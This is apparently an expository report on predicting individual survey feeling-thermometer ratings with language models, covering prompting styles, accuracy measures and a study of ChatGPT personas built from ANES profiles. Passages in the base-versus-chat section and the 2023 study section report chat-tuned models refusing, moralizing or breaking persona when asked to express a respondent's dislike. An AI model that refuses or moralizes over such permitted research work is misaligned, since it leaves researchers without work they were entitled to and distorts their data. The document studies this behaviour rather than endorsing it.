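# Predicting Individual Survey Attitudes with Language Models: Feeling Thermometers and Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Prompting

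## Feeling thermometers and how a language model is asked to predict one

A feeling thermometer is a survey question that asks a person to rate a group or a public figure from 0 to 100 degrees, where 0 is cold, 50 is neutral and 100 is warm. It is best known from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a series of academic surveys of the American public around national elections, which has used it since 1964. In recent years, researchers have also used it to test large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The researchers describe a real respondent to the model, ask what rating that respondent gave, and compare the model's answer with the recorded rating.

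The human rating and the model's prediction are each a single number between 0 and 100, but comparing them is less simple than it looks. The human rating is a rough measurement, and the model's prediction depends heavily on the information and instructions in the prompt.

### The survey question

The instructions have changed little in sixty years. The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems (CSES, 2025) publishes the paper questionnaire for the 2024 pre-election survey. On it, ratings above 50 mean that the respondent feels favorable and warm toward the target. Ratings below 50 mean that the respondent does not feel favorable and does not "care too much for" the target, and 50 is for people who feel neither particularly warm nor cold. Respondents then rate nine targets: Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, J.D. Vance, Tim Walz, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the two major parties, and the MAGA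 movement around Trump. The questionnaire also collects most of what researchers later put into a profile, including age, sex, race, education, family income, and party identification on a seven-point scale.

After the election, ANES re-interviews the same people with a longer list. The 2024 follow-up questionnaire (ANES, 2025) has 29 targets. Five are politicians, and the rest are institutions (Congress, the FBI), organizations (the National Rifle Association, Planned Parenthood), racial and religious groups, movements, and broad categories such as rural Americans and big business. The first version was narrower. The show card recorded in ANES's *1964 Time Series Study* lists 15 groups and no individual politicians.

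The meaning of a 50 rating has changed over time. The University of Michigan's *VAR CF0201 DEMOCRATS THERMOMETER*, an entry in the codebook for the combined ANES data, gives the wording year by year. From 1964 to 1968 interviewers told people to choose 50 if they knew little about a group, and ANES coded "don't know" as 50 too. From the 1970s onward interviewers told respondents to pass over a group or name they did not know. The 2024 paper questionnaires contain no such instruction, so a person who had never heard of Tim Walz could leave the space empty or write 50. A 50 can mean indifference, mixed feelings or ignorance, and the data file does not distinguish them. The codebook entry, as it stood in 2001, also shows that the file stores every rating from 97 to 100 as 97. A researcher who scores predictions against that variable will record a three-degree error when a model correctly predicts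 100.

### Why human ratings are noisy

In face-to-face interviews, ANES gave respondents a card showing a thermometer with verbal labels at nine points. *Evaluation of the Feeling Thermometer*, an assessment by the political scientists Herbert Weisberg and Arthur Miller for the ANES board, reports that 96% of the ratings people gave five leading politicians in the 1978 survey fell on one of those nine points. In March 1979, Weisberg and Miller gave a pilot sample a card with labels only at 0, 50 and 100, and ratings of the same five politicians shifted to other numbers.

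| Degrees | Label on the nine-label card | Share of ratings, nine labels (1978) | Share of ratings, three labels (1979) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | very warm or favorable | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| 85 | quite warm | 15.3% | 1.9% |
| 75 | no label | 0.8% | 10.8% |
| 70 | fairly warm | 19.1% | 4.0% |
| 60 | a bit more warm than cold | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| 50 | no feeling at all | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| 40 | a bit more cold | 7.2% | 4.6% |
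| 30 | fairly cold | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 15 | quite cold | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 0 | very cold | 4.4% | 7.5% |

Even with the sparser card, 96% of the ratings were multiples of five. People who write 70 are choosing a round number that roughly matches their feelings, and their choice depends partly on the card. A model that predicts 75 for someone who wrote 85 may therefore have judged that person's feelings correctly.

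The interview method also affects the ratings. In the 1978 survey, some interviewers forgot to ask about the two parties, so ANES telephoned those respondents afterwards. Ratings of exactly 50 made up 38% of the telephone answers and 29% of the in-person ones. Tyler and Iyengar (2023), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, found that the move from face-to-face to online interviews had moderately inflated the hostility that partisans express toward the other side. They still judged the long rise in hostility to be real. The share of partisans who rate the opposing party at 0, the bottom of the scale, rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020. Tyler and Iyengar also had some respondents answer about 40 political questions first and others answer questions about shopping and leisure. The political questions did not push the party ratings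 further apart.

People also differ in how they use the scale. Using the 1984 ANES, Wilcox and colleagues found that some respondents give higher temperatures to everybody and some spread their ratings over a wider range. Respondents' feelings about the groups only partly explained these habits. Two respondents with the same mild liking for labor unions might write 60 and 85. Age, race and party do little to help predict which number a respondent will write, but a few of the respondent's other ratings might help.

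Finally, people often give a different rating when asked again. Weisberg and Miller had one set of respondents rate the same politicians twice, about three weeks apart. The correlation between the two ratings ranged from .61 for Gerald Ford to .73 for Jimmy Carter and averaged .66, so the first rating accounted for less than half of the variation in the second. About a third of the ratings moved between the cold side, the midpoint and the warm side. Some of this change comes from the design, because respondents saw a three-label card the first time and a nine-label card the second. The figures therefore probably understate how stable people are when the question stays the same. Still, no predictor can be expected to match a person's answer more closely than the person does when asked again, a limit called the retest ceiling.

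The order in which people rank targets seems more robust than the numbers they give. Among 62 respondents who rated all five politicians and also ranked them directly in the same interview, the two methods agreed on 90% of the pairs that had different ratings. There is little reason to blame the length of the scale for the weaker numbers. *Feeling thermometers versus 7-point scales* (1997) found that questions with more answer categories were more reliable and more valid, although Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don’t Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, say that psychologists have not agreed on whether scales from 0 to 100 measure best. A thermometer rating seems to carry real information about a person, at a resolution of perhaps ten degrees.

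### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a number. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Software then picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If a prompt ends with "she rated labor unions at", most of the probability will fall on numbers. For example, 50 might have a probability of 0.3, 60 a probability of 0.2 and 40 a probability of 0.15. The choice is random, so the same prompt can produce 60 on one run and 40 on the next, unless the researcher sets the software to always pick the most likely token. Everything the researcher puts in the prompt affects the answer by changing these probabilities.

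A base model has gone through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions. A chat-tuned model has been trained further on examples of instructions with good responses and on human judgments of which response is better. It follows instructions, and it has usually also learned to decline some requests. Most people who use AI chatbots have used only chat-tuned models.

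Base and chat-tuned models differ when the task involves dislike. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models, each in a base and a chat-tuned version, on 450 short first-person texts. Each text stated an identity and an attitude, for example a Republican who dislikes Democrats, and broke off where the speaker was about to give an opinion. Base models refused about 2% of the time and moralized in about 1% of cases. Given the same texts, the chat-tuned versions added moral commentary in roughly 40% of their completions. Many also replied as an AI assistant instead of as the speaker, and almost a quarter of the completions still contained such remarks when the models were explicitly told not to make them. A third of the texts called for dislike, and about a third of the base models'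 completions said something negative about the group. For the chat-tuned versions, the share was only about 9%, even with the explicit instruction.

These models date from 2024, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. The pattern is still a reason for caution in thermometer work, because nearly half the scale records cold feelings. Base models, however, cope badly with complex tasks such as multiple-choice questions, and Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind is better in every respect. In practice, a researcher gives a base model a sentence to finish and a chat-tuned model a question to answer, so comparing the models also means comparing two prompts.

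### One respondent, three prompts

Suppose that a respondent in the 2024 survey is a married woman of 58 and that the target is labor unions. She and all the ratings below are invented. The shortest version of the prompt gives her profile and nothing else:

> In a 2024 national survey in the United States, people rated groups on a feeling thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. One respondent is a married 58-year-old white woman with some college education and a family income between $60,000 and $99,999. She calls herself an independent who leans Republican. What rating did she give labor unions? Reply with a whole number only.

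This is called zero-shot prompting because the model sees no solved examples. It must rely on what its training text contained about people like her and about unions.

For the second version, the researcher adds some of her other answers just before the final question:

> She rated the police at 85, big business at 40, Donald Trump at 60 and the Democratic Party at 30.

This is same-person context. It describes her more specifically, since a Republican leaner who is cool toward big business may not share her party's usual view of unions. It also partly shows how she uses the scale.

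The third version leaves her other answers out and puts solved cases of other people ahead of her profile:

> A 34-year-old single Black man with a bachelor's degree and a family income between $30,000 and $59,999, who calls himself a strong Democrat, rated labor unions at 85. A 71-year-old widowed white man with a high school diploma and a family income between $30,000 and $59,999, who calls himself a strong Republican, rated labor unions at 40.

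This is few-shot prompting. It gives the model two examples of a profile paired with a rating, along with a hint that people answer in round numbers, but no new information about the woman. Some researchers combine the second and third versions.

The research literature uses these terms loosely. In *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning*, Simmons and Savinov (2024) varied both the number of known ratings for the group they wanted to predict (up to ten) and the number of completed examples from other groups (up to six), and called both in-context learning. The ratings they predicted were averages for 220 demographic groups, so each "respondent" was a composite rather than a particular person. "Context" is used even more loosely, since in computer science it can mean everything in the prompt. In this report, zero-shot, same-person context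 and few-shot keep the separate meanings shown in the three prompts, because they supply different information and there is no reason to expect them to help equally.

The line between a profile and same-person context is partly a matter of convention. Most researchers include party identification in the profile, even though it is an answer to a political question. Vote choice is harder to classify. In the 2024 questionnaire, respondents say which candidate they prefer a few questions before they rate Donald Trump, so a prompt that includes the first answer largely reveals the second. When two studies report different accuracy, a good first step is to compare what their profiles contain.

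### Own view, persona and prediction

Researchers use the three prompts above to ask a language model what somebody else said. They also ask models two other kinds of question, and the answers are easy to confuse.

A researcher can ask a language model for a feeling thermometer rating in three ways. The first is to ask the model directly, "How warm do you feel toward labor unions?" The answer is the model's default output, which the researcher can compare with a population average but can't check against an individual respondent's answer. The second is a persona prompt, which has the model speak as the respondent. It begins "You are a 58-year-old white woman" and then asks her the survey question. Studies that generate whole artificial samples usually use this form. The third is a prediction prompt, which describes the woman in the third person and asks the model to estimate what she answered.

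Persona and prediction prompts can contain the same facts but call for different ratings. Suppose that half of the women with this profile rate unions at 30 and half at 70. A model that impersonates them well would give 30 on some runs and 70 on others, reproducing the split over many runs. A model asked to predict each woman's rating, keeping the typical error small and avoiding large misses, would give 50 every time, even though none of the women gave that rating. Persona prompts should therefore be judged on distributional fidelity (matching the pattern of answers in a population) and prediction prompts on individual accuracy (coming close to each person's own answer), but published comparisons do not always separate the two.

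With a persona prompt, the model's default view may also leak into the role. Lyman and colleagues counted remarks made in the assistant's own voice, which are an obvious form of this because anyone reading the output can see them. When the output is only a number, a reader can't tell whether a rating of 50 means that the model predicted the woman was neutral or that it avoided expressing dislike.

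### Where the method comes from

Using survey profiles in this way took hold with "Out of One, Many" (2023), by Lisa Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University. They used GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020. For each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 ANES, they wrote a short first-person backstory from the survey answers and had the model complete a sentence about that person's vote. They called the procedure silicon sampling. It depends on a property they named algorithmic fidelity, which Lyman and colleagues quote as the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model "accurately mirror those within a range of human sub-populations".

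GPT-3's predictions put Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote in 2012 at 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the ANES respondents. In a further study, the researchers supplied eleven of a person's survey answers and had GPT-3 produce the twelfth. The associations between answers to different questions were similar to those among real respondents. The researchers call this setup zero-shot because it contains no solved examples. In this report, the attitudes among those eleven answers are called same-person context.

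Argyle and colleagues claimed that a model with enough fidelity could stand in for groups of people in early research, such as trying out hypotheses before paying for a survey. They said this did not mean it could simulate a specific individual, and they did not score the survey answers person by person. Predicting one woman's rating of labor unions is therefore a stricter test than the one GPT-3 passed.

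Later researchers tested the claim about groups, with mixed results. Lyman and colleagues cite a study by Hewitt and co-authors in which results from GPT-4's simulated samples correlated at .85 with the results of 476 experimental treatments. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compared human and simulated participants talking about changing their behavior and found the fidelity too low for research use. Most of the human participants mentioned retirement, for example, but the simulated ones never did, even when their age and health made it likely. Bisbee and colleagues ran the test closest to the present subject, giving ChatGPT ANES profiles and thermometer questions. According to Simmons and Savinov, its ratings were more extreme and less varied than those of the real respondents.

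## How the accuracy of a predicted rating is measured

Once a model has predicted a rating for every respondent, the researcher can compare the predictions with the real answers in many ways. Which predictions look best often depends on the measure used. Four invented respondents, who rate labor unions at 0, 30, 70 and 100, are enough to show most of the differences between measures.

| Predictor | Predictions, in the same order | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Correlation |
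|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for everyone | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 35 | 38 | undefined |
| Right order, narrow range | 35, 44, 56, 65 | 24.5 | 27 | 1 |
| Reversed | 100, 70, 30, 0 | 70 | 76 | −1 |

### Errors and correlation

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance in degrees between prediction and answer. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is also in degrees, but it squares each miss before averaging. With ŷᵢ for the prediction, yᵢ for the real rating and n for the number of respondents:

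MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²]

One 40-degree miss adds as much to the sum of squared errors as four 20-degree misses. An RMSE far above the MAE therefore suggests a few very large misses.

If everyone must get the same predicted rating, the mean gives the lowest RMSE and the median gives the lowest MAE. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults and compared the results with the same people's answers and choices. For choices in five economic games, on a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the sample mean gave an MAE of 0.28. A model they fine-tuned with only demographic descriptions of the participants reached 0.25, but it gave every participant the same answer within each game. Its lower error therefore came only from choosing a better constant for each game.

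Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether people with higher predictions also gave higher ratings. It doesn't depend on the overall level or spread of the predictions, so the narrow-range predictor in the table has a perfect correlation even though it misses by 24.5 degrees on average. Park and colleagues found a less extreme example of this in personality scores. Simulations built from interviews and simulations built from survey answers had almost the same correlation with the real scores (0.83 and 0.82). But the interview simulations had a larger MAE on the five-point scale (0.57 against 0.49) because they misjudged people's overall level and exaggerated the differences between their traits.

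The correlation between predicted and actual thermometer ratings can be calculated across respondents for a single target, across targets for a single respondent, or over all the ratings pooled together. If most people feel warmer toward the police than toward Congress, a model that predicts ratings only from each target's popularity will do well across targets and in the pooled data. Only the correlation across respondents for a single target shows whether the model can distinguish between respondents. The personality correlation of 0.83 above was calculated within each person, while across people the same interview simulations reached only 0.56.

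### Exact matches and baselines

Exact-match accuracy is the share of predictions that are identical to the respondent's answer. It suits questions with few options but is harsh on a feeling thermometer, where predicting 75 for someone who answered 85 is as wrong as predicting 0. To avoid this, a researcher can group the predicted and actual ratings into cold, neutral and warm before comparing them.

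Even then, a high figure may mean nothing. Suppose that 90% of respondents feel warm toward a target. A program that prints "warm" for everyone is 90% accurate without using any information about anyone. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, make this point about policy opinions and report the proportionate reduction in error alongside accuracy:

PRE = (E1 − E2) / E1

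E1 is the number of errors made by the baseline, which always predicts the majority answer, and E2 is the number made by the model. Among 1,000 respondents, the program that always prints "warm" makes 100 errors. A model with 92% accuracy makes 80, so its PRE is 0.2. A model with 88% accuracy makes 120, so its PRE is −0.2. On a question that splits people evenly, 75% accuracy gives a PRE of 0.5. In the policy data, an accuracy of 72.1% corresponded to a PRE of 0.346.

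PRE can also be used for ratings in degrees. It equals R², the share of the variance that the predictions account for, when the errors are squared and the baseline is the mean. With absolute errors, the narrow-range predictor in the table has a PRE of 0.3 relative to always predicting 50, and the reversed predictor has a PRE of −1.

The majority answer is the weakest baseline worth using. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared language models with four:

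- the most common answer to the question
- a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics
- a logistic regression on those demographics
- a random forest, which combines many decision trees

They fitted each baseline on half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half. On ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, their best language model gave the right answer 58.9% of the time. The lookup table was equally accurate, and the regression was right 62.2% of the time.

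These baselines have an advantage over zero-shot prompting because they learn from other people's answers to the question they predict. How much this helps depends on how many answers they have. Park and colleagues trained decision trees on demographics and other survey answers, and the trees were 57.6% accurate with 25 participants' answers to the target question, 69.8% with 200, and 72.6% with about 840. A language model that only matches a regression is of little use to a researcher who already has a thousand ratings of a politician, but it would be quite useful if no survey had asked about that politician yet, because there would be no ratings to fit the regression on.

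### The retest ceiling

Park and colleagues asked the same participants their questions again two weeks later. On 150 GSS questions, people repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time. Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by this retest figure, and Shor and colleagues describe such a normalization in an earlier version of the study. A reasonable argument for it is that a model should not lose marks for missing an answer the person would not have repeated.

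Dividing raises every score, however, including scores that reflect no knowledge of the individual. In the same data, simulations built from demographic profiles were 60.4% accurate, which becomes 76% after division. Always choosing the sample's most common answer was 59.3% accurate, which becomes 75%. A reader told that a model achieves "76% of human consistency" would probably not guess that it is one point better than a constant. It is more informative to put zero at the baseline and one at the ceiling:

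(model − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

On this scale the demographic simulations score 0.05. The most accurate prompts, at 72.8%, score 0.67, compared with 0.92 after simple division.

A model's accuracy can also exceed the retest ceiling, because a retest compares two noisy answers, whereas a prediction need not be noisy. Suppose that a respondent would write 50 on 70% of occasions and 60 on the other 30%. Two independent answers from her agree with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, but a model that always predicts 50 for her is right 70% of the time. A model that beats the retest figure has therefore not necessarily seen the answers. In practice, people may remember their first answer, which raises retest agreement.

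For correlations there is an older adjustment, Spearman's correction, which divides by a square root:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of answers × reliability of predictions)

Reliability here means the correlation between two rounds of answers, or between two runs of the model. The thermometer ratings of politicians in the 1979 pilot had an average retest correlation of 0.66. If a model gives the same prediction on every run, a correlation of 0.50 with such ratings is corrected to 0.62 by dividing it by the square root of 0.66. Dividing by 0.66 would give 0.76, which is too high. For GSS questions with ordered answers, the correction raised Park and colleagues' best correlation from 0.64 to 0.74. The corrected figure estimates how well the model tracks a person's stable attitude, while the uncorrected figure measures how well it predicts the recorded answer. Both are worth reporting if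 they are clearly labeled.

### Accurate individuals or a realistic population

All of these measures concern individual accuracy, which can be poor even when distributional fidelity is perfect. The reversed predictor produces the same set of ratings that the four people gave (0, 30, 70 and 100), so the average, the spread and the share of people at each point are all exactly right. But its prediction for each person is wrong, and its MAE is 70, twice what the researcher would get by predicting 50 for everyone.

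When Chen and colleagues asked four models for a probability for each answer option, three gave distributions within 0.02 of the GSS population's on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. But none of the models predicted individuals' answers better than the lookup table did.

One might expect a better model to do well at both. For a model that gives one number per person, this is impossible unless the profile fully determines the rating. The reason is a standard result about variance. Let Y be the rating and X the profile, so that E[Y|X] is the average rating among people with a given profile. Each person's rating is that average plus a personal deviation. Within every profile the deviations average zero, so they are uncorrelated with the profile averages, and the variances simply add:

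Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

Var(E[Y|X]) is the variance in the mean rating between profiles. E[Var(Y|X)] is the average variance in ratings among people who share a profile, which no model can predict from the profile alone.

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 30, and so a variance of 900, and the profile explains 40% of that variance. Then 360 of the variance is between profiles and 540 is within them. Predicting each profile's average rating gives the lowest squared error possible from the profile alone. These predictions have an RMSE of √540, or about 23, and a standard deviation of √360, or about 19, so even the best predictions vary much less than the real ratings.

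A model could instead draw a rating at random from those that people with the profile give. This restores the standard deviation of the predictions to 30. But each prediction now has a random deviation independent of the respondent's, so the error variance doubles to 1,080 and the RMSE rises to about 33, compared with 30 for predicting the overall mean for everyone. Even a perfect simulation of the population would therefore predict individual ratings less accurately than a constant if the profile explained less than half of the variance.

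A third possibility is to stretch the profile averages away from the overall mean until their standard deviation is 30.

| Predictor | Standard deviation | RMSE | Correlation | Share of its variance due to the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean for everyone | 0 | 30 | undefined | none to explain |
| Profile average | 19 | 23 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Stretched profile average | 30 | 26 | 0.63 | 100% |
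| Random draw within the profile | 30 | 33 | 0.40 | 40% |

Stretching the predictions gives them the same spread as real people's ratings but adds three degrees of error. It also makes differences between groups far too large, because the profile explains all of the variance in the stretched predictions, compared with 40% among real people (last column).

Language models seem to do something like this. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) gave two models the profiles of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey and had the models answer 15 of its attitude questions. A regression on the profiles explained 19% of the variance in the human answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had 87% as much variance as the human ones, and the part due to the profile alone was 62% of the human variance. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 62% and 47%. A model that predicted the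 average answer for each profile would have shown 19% for both, and one that drew its answers from the human distribution for each profile would have shown 100% and 19%. The models' answers correlated with those of the actual respondents at 0.28 and 0.26, while the best possible use of the profile would have given about 0.44.

Spread alone is therefore a poor test of accuracy. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that simulated well-being answers vary much less than human ones but largely preserve the differences in variation between income groups. Ordinary statistical models also compress the spread. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) predicted two vaccine attitudes of 340 GSS respondents, and their regression's predictions had only 71% and 83% of the real variance.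 A fair comparison for a language model's spread is with the spread of a regression that uses the same profile.

Huang and Lee also show how a popular agreement score can mislead. Quadratic-weighted kappa (κ) compares the mean squared error (MSE) with what one would expect after shuffling the predictions among the respondents:

κ = 1 − MSE / [Var(ŷ) + Var(y) + (difference in means)²]

Because the variance of the predictions is in the denominator, κ can rise when predictions spread out, even if errors grow. In the example above, stretching the profile averages raises κ from 0.57 to 0.63 but also raises the RMSE from 23 to 26. In their data, changing the prompt raised κ in 23 comparisons, and squared error also rose in eight of them. On a five-point question about vaccine safety, the model with the highest κ, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had the largest MAE. On the other question, a more formal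 prompt lowered the same model's MAE but moved its overall distribution further from the human one. Both changes narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

A researcher can avoid much of the conflict by asking for probabilities instead of a single rating. Take the profile from the previous section, where half of the women rate unions at 30 and half at 70. A model that gives each rating a probability of 0.5 matches the split in the group and reflects the uncertainty about each woman. Two common scores for such predictions are the log-loss and the Brier score, and lower is better for both. The log-loss is −ln of the probability given to the true answer. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true answer and 0 for the rest. The model above has a log-loss of 0.69 for every woman,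 while a model that is certain of 30 has a log-loss of 0 for half of them and infinity for the others.

### Scoring a distribution

To measure accuracy for a population, the researcher compares the share of people predicted to give each rating with the share who actually gave it, regardless of who gave which answer. The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of degrees the predicted ratings would have to shift to match the real distribution. It is 0 for the reversed predictor and 35 for the constant 50. Most other measures sort the ratings into bins and ignore how far apart the bins are, so mistaking 50 for 60 can count as much as mistaking it for 100.

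Measures of how well distributions match can also disagree. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports simulated answers to a security survey that were close to the human ones on the Jensen–Shannon divergence but differed greatly from them on a chi-square test, which is sensitive to the excess weight the models had put on rare options. Predicted distributions also need to be compared with a baseline. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models repeat an experiment on buying instant noodles in Korea. For the quantity bought, no model came closer to the human distribution than a baseline that pooled the human answers across experimental conditions, and some models that matched the human averages well were further off than that baseline. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adds a separate check of whether the relations between people's characteristics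 and their answers match those in the human data, which would detect the stretched predictions in the table above.

One distribution score needs a closer look because its inventors have applied it to ANES thermometers. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*, present LLM-S³, a benchmark of 11 public datasets. Its numerical targets include the thermometers for Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The score starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where Pᵢ is the predicted share of answers in bin i and Qᵢ the real share:

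D = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The benchmark converts it into a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and averages the scores over the targets in a dataset:

S = ln(1 + 1/D) / [1 + ln(1 + 1/D)]

For D = 0.5, 1 + 1/D is 3, and ln 3 is about 1.10, so S = 1.10/2.10, or about 0.52. A model can reach about the same score just by putting every respondent in one bin, if that bin really holds 60% of people, because D is then ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Bins that the model never uses add nothing to the sum. If P and Q were swapped, the same predictions would have an infinite divergence.

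S is not a percentage. A divergence of 0.1 gives an S of 0.71, and even a divergence of 0.01 gives only 0.82. The ANES scores in the benchmark, between 0.46 and 0.57, correspond to divergences of very roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

S also does not measure individual accuracy. It approaches 1 as D approaches 0, so the reversed predictor would get a perfect score despite missing by an average of 70 degrees. Zhao and colleagues state that their numerical tasks aim to predict the population's distribution, not individual respondents' values. For individual respondents, they use exact-match accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

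## Zero-shot prediction from a demographic profile

The simplest way to predict a person's rating is to give a language model their demographic profile and nothing else. Political scientists at Vanderbilt University carried out the main test of this approach on feeling thermometers in 2023. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate 16 groups in the role of each of 7,530 people who had answered the 2016 or 2020 ANES. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, so the exact figures are long out of date. The study still matters because it compares ChatGPT's ratings with human ones in several ways, and because later researchers have found some of the same errors in much newer models.

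### The thermometer test of 2023

The first part of the prompt was a persona that gave the survey year and the respondent's age, marital status, race or ethnicity, gender, education, income, ideology (on seven levels), party, voter registration and interest in politics. The second part repeated the ANES thermometer instructions almost word for word and listed the targets: the Democratic and Republican parties, Democrats and Republicans as people, liberals, conservatives, four racial and ethnic groups, Muslims, Christians, Jews, immigrants, gays and lesbians, and women. ChatGPT had to return a table with a rating, an explanation and a confidence level for each target. Asking about each target in a separate prompt made no real difference.

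Bisbee and colleagues needed several attempts to get usable answers from ChatGPT, as they describe in *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). When early prompts just asked it to imagine being someone, it often refused or answered in prose that was hard to process. It refused less often once the prompt told it to answer from the person's perspective and to use only the political knowledge that person would have.

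Because ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run, Bisbee and colleagues collected 30 for each respondent, or about 3.6 million ratings. A few ratings were missing, mostly because ChatGPT formatted the table wrongly. The main analysis covers 11 of the groups and compares the average of the 30 answers with the respondent's own rating. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of what the model predicts for a profile but removes variation, so they used only the first of the 30 answers when calculating uncertainty.

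The conditions favored the model. The survey is one of the best known in American politics, the prompt named the year, and both years preceded ChatGPT's training cutoff. Nearly half of the profile was political, and ideology and party strongly predict how someone rates liberals or Republicans.

### Averages, spread and partisans

ChatGPT's mean rating for every target fell within one standard deviation of the human mean, and its order of the targets from coldest to warmest was largely the same as the human order. However, one standard deviation is a generous margin. It is roughly 20 degrees for the political targets, so a model could miss every one of those means by 15 degrees and still be within that margin.

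The model's ratings were less spread out than the human ones, especially for racial and religious groups, even though they included random variation from run to run. Some narrowing is normal when a model predicts each profile's average, but this prompt asked the model to answer as a persona, and good impersonations would vary as much as real people do.

Bisbee and colleagues found problems with the averages when they separated the respondents by party. ChatGPT's simulated Democrats rated liberals higher than real Democrats did, and conservatives lower. The simulated Republicans' ratings were also too extreme, particularly those of Black Republicans. The differences were between 10 and 20 degrees, but they didn't show in the overall means because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Someone who relied on the synthetic ratings would conclude that Americans are more hostile to each other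 than they are.

If the model gives nearly everyone in a party the same strong opinion, its predictions will have both too little spread overall and too much difference between parties. Some real Democrats rate conservatives at 60. A simulation that places almost all Democrats near 20 has less variation within the party and a wider gap between the parties.

### Regressions and confidence intervals

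Political scientists usually care less about average ratings than about who gives which rating. To study this, they regress the rating on the respondents' characteristics. Bisbee and colleagues fitted a regression that combines human and synthetic ratings of the same target, which can be written as:

rating = a + b·x + D·(c + λ·x) + error

Here x stands for the characteristics in the profile, and D is 1 for a ChatGPT rating and 0 for a human one. The coefficients b describe how ratings vary with each characteristic among real people, and each λ is the difference between ChatGPT's coefficient and the human one. If ChatGPT had reproduced the human relationships exactly, every λ would be zero.

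The 11 targets and two survey years gave 22 such regressions. ChatGPT's coefficients differed significantly from the human ones in 48% of cases, and 32% of those (about 15% of all coefficients) had the opposite sign. A reversed sign would lead a researcher using the synthetic data to report, for example, that older people feel warmer toward a group when they in fact feel cooler. The coefficients for ideology were closest to the human ones. Those for party had the right sign but were too large in magnitude, and those for the other characteristics were far less accurate.

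The 48% depends on the sample size as well as on ChatGPT, because with thousands of respondents even a difference of a degree or two can be statistically significant. Sign changes are also easiest when the human coefficient is close to zero, where the error may matter little in practice. But researchers often study these weaker relationships because the strong ones, such as conservatives' warmth toward other conservatives, are already well known.

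The same large samples make the synthetic averages look more certain than they are. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) reuses the GPT-3.5 ratings to estimate the mean of each ANES thermometer. It first treats the synthetic ratings as if real people had given them and calculates ordinary confidence intervals, which should contain the human mean 85% of the time but did so in 3% of cases. With thousands of ratings, such an interval extends less than a degree on either side of the synthetic mean, so a bias of two or three degrees is enough to put the human mean outside it. More synthetic respondents would narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

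### How synthetic ratings mislead a sample-size calculation

One proposed use of simulated respondents is to plan a study before paying for it. A researcher needs to know how many people to interview, which depends on the size of the effect and how much people's answers vary. Bisbee and colleagues used the example of affective polarization, which is how much warmer partisans feel toward their own side than the other. In the 2012 ANES, the average gap was 47.4 degrees. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether it has grown since then.

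In the 2016 and 2020 surveys combined, the human gap was 7.8 degrees wider than in 2012, with a standard deviation of 31.4. According to ChatGPT's ratings, it was 12.5 degrees wider, with a standard deviation of 16.1. For a test at the 5% significance level with a 99% chance of detecting the increase, the required number of partisans is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 2.33)² × (standard deviation / increase)²

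The first number in the brackets comes from the significance level and the second from the power of the test, which is the 99% chance of detection. Together they give a multiplier of about 18.4.

| | ANES respondents | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Increase since 2012 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard deviation | 31.4 | 16.1 |
| Standard deviation / increase, squared | 16.2 | 1.66 |
| Partisans needed, by the formula | 298 | 31 |
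| Partisans needed, with a small-sample correction | about 300 | 33 |

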